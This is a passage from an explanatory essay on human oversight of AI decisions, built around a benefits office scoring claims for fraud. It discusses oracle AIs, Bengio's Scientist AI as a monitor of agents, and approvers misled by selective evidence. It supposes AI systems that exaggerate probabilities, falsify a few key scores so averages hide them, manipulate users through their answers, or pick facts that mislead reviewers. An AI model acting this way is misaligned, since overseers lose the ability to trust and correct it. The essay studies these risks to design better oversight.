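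A narrow output can still be false. The system could report a 90% chance of fraud for claims that it estimates at 70%. But if the office investigates 200 of those claims and finds fraud in only 140, it will discover the exaggeration. It would be harder to test 200 essays this way. The protection is weaker against a system that reports false numbers for only a few important claims, because these would hardly change the average.

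### Question-answering systems and Scientist AI

Researchers on advanced AI proposed narrow outputs long before coding agents existed. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. People would decide whether to act on the answers, so the AI would have no direct power over the world. The paper argued that an oracle would be safer than an equally capable AI that was free to act, but still not safe, because an oracle much more intelligent than its users might manipulate them through its answers.

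Armstrong later worked with Xavier O'Rourke on designs that would reduce this danger. In one, the oracle chooses its answer from a short list that people wrote in advance. It might select one of five possible causes of a power failure, but it could not write a paragraph arguing that engineers should give it access to the grid. The design works only if the people who write the list have already thought of the right answer, so it suits diagnosis better than invention.

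Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would be designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would continue to use several theories when the data did not settle which was right.

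Suppose a claimant's stated rent is far above his income. The system assigns a 70% probability to the theory that he entered the yearly figure by mistake and 30% to the theory that he inflated the rent. If the first theory is true, there is a 95% chance that a refusal would hurt an honest claimant, and if the second is true, a 5% chance. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. A system that assumed the more likely theory was true would report 95%, which is too high.

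Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could also supervise AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. With a limit of 10%, the Scientist AI would block the refusal in this example. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and set the limit. The proposal also depends on building a very capable system with no goals of its own, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

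The main objection to all these designs is that a narrow answer is harder to check in individual cases. An officer who sees only "68%" can't tell that the system used a yearly rent to calculate it. Hiding the system's argument keeps it from misleading her, but she also loses the benefit of the argument when it is good.

Narrow answers are also less useful. A programmer who wants working code gains little from a system that can only estimate whether her own code will fail. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would prefer agents because an AI that only gives advice has to wait for someone to act on it. An organisation in a hurry can also turn an oracle into an agent by connecting its answers directly to software that carries them out.

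An office can avoid part of this conflict by limiting the system's output to something narrow, such as a probability, and having the officer read the file for the evidence.

### Information the system did not select

A system can mislead an approver without stating anything false, so it matters who chooses what the approver reads. Suppose a claimant's file contains 20 relevant facts, of which six suggest fraud and 14 suggest honesty. If the system recommends refusal and lists only the six, the officer reviewing the claim can check them against the file and find them all correct. Careful checking may therefore make her more confident in the wrong answer.

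If she instead read five of the 20 facts at random, she would almost certainly see something in the claimant's favour, because the chance that all five would suggest fraud is only about one in 2,600. The system's selection can be worse than a random one even if it was not designed to mislead her. It may list the facts that contributed most to its score, and if the model has misinterpreted the case, those will be the facts it misinterpreted.

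A strike in the Iran war illustrates the danger of relying on a single source. According to Money.bg, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American cruise missile had probably hit a primary school in Minab. More than 165 people died, most of them schoolgirls. People familiar with the findings said that the strike used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and that bright murals covered its walls.

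The Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had contributed to the mistake, and the old coordinates may have misled people even without AI. But a reviewer who checked a proposed target only against the database it came from would have found a match, however long they spent. A recent photograph could have exposed the error, perhaps in less than a minute.

Neely argues that approvers need independent context as well as the agent's own account of the action it proposes. In the benefits office, managers could decide in advance which records the officer sees with each kind of claim, so that the software can't leave out the bank statement that explains the rent. The officer could also read the claimant's account before the system's reasons.

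The claimant is often the best independent source. But asking him takes longer than reading a summary, and if an office expects an officer to approve a refusal every 20 seconds, she has no time to ask him.
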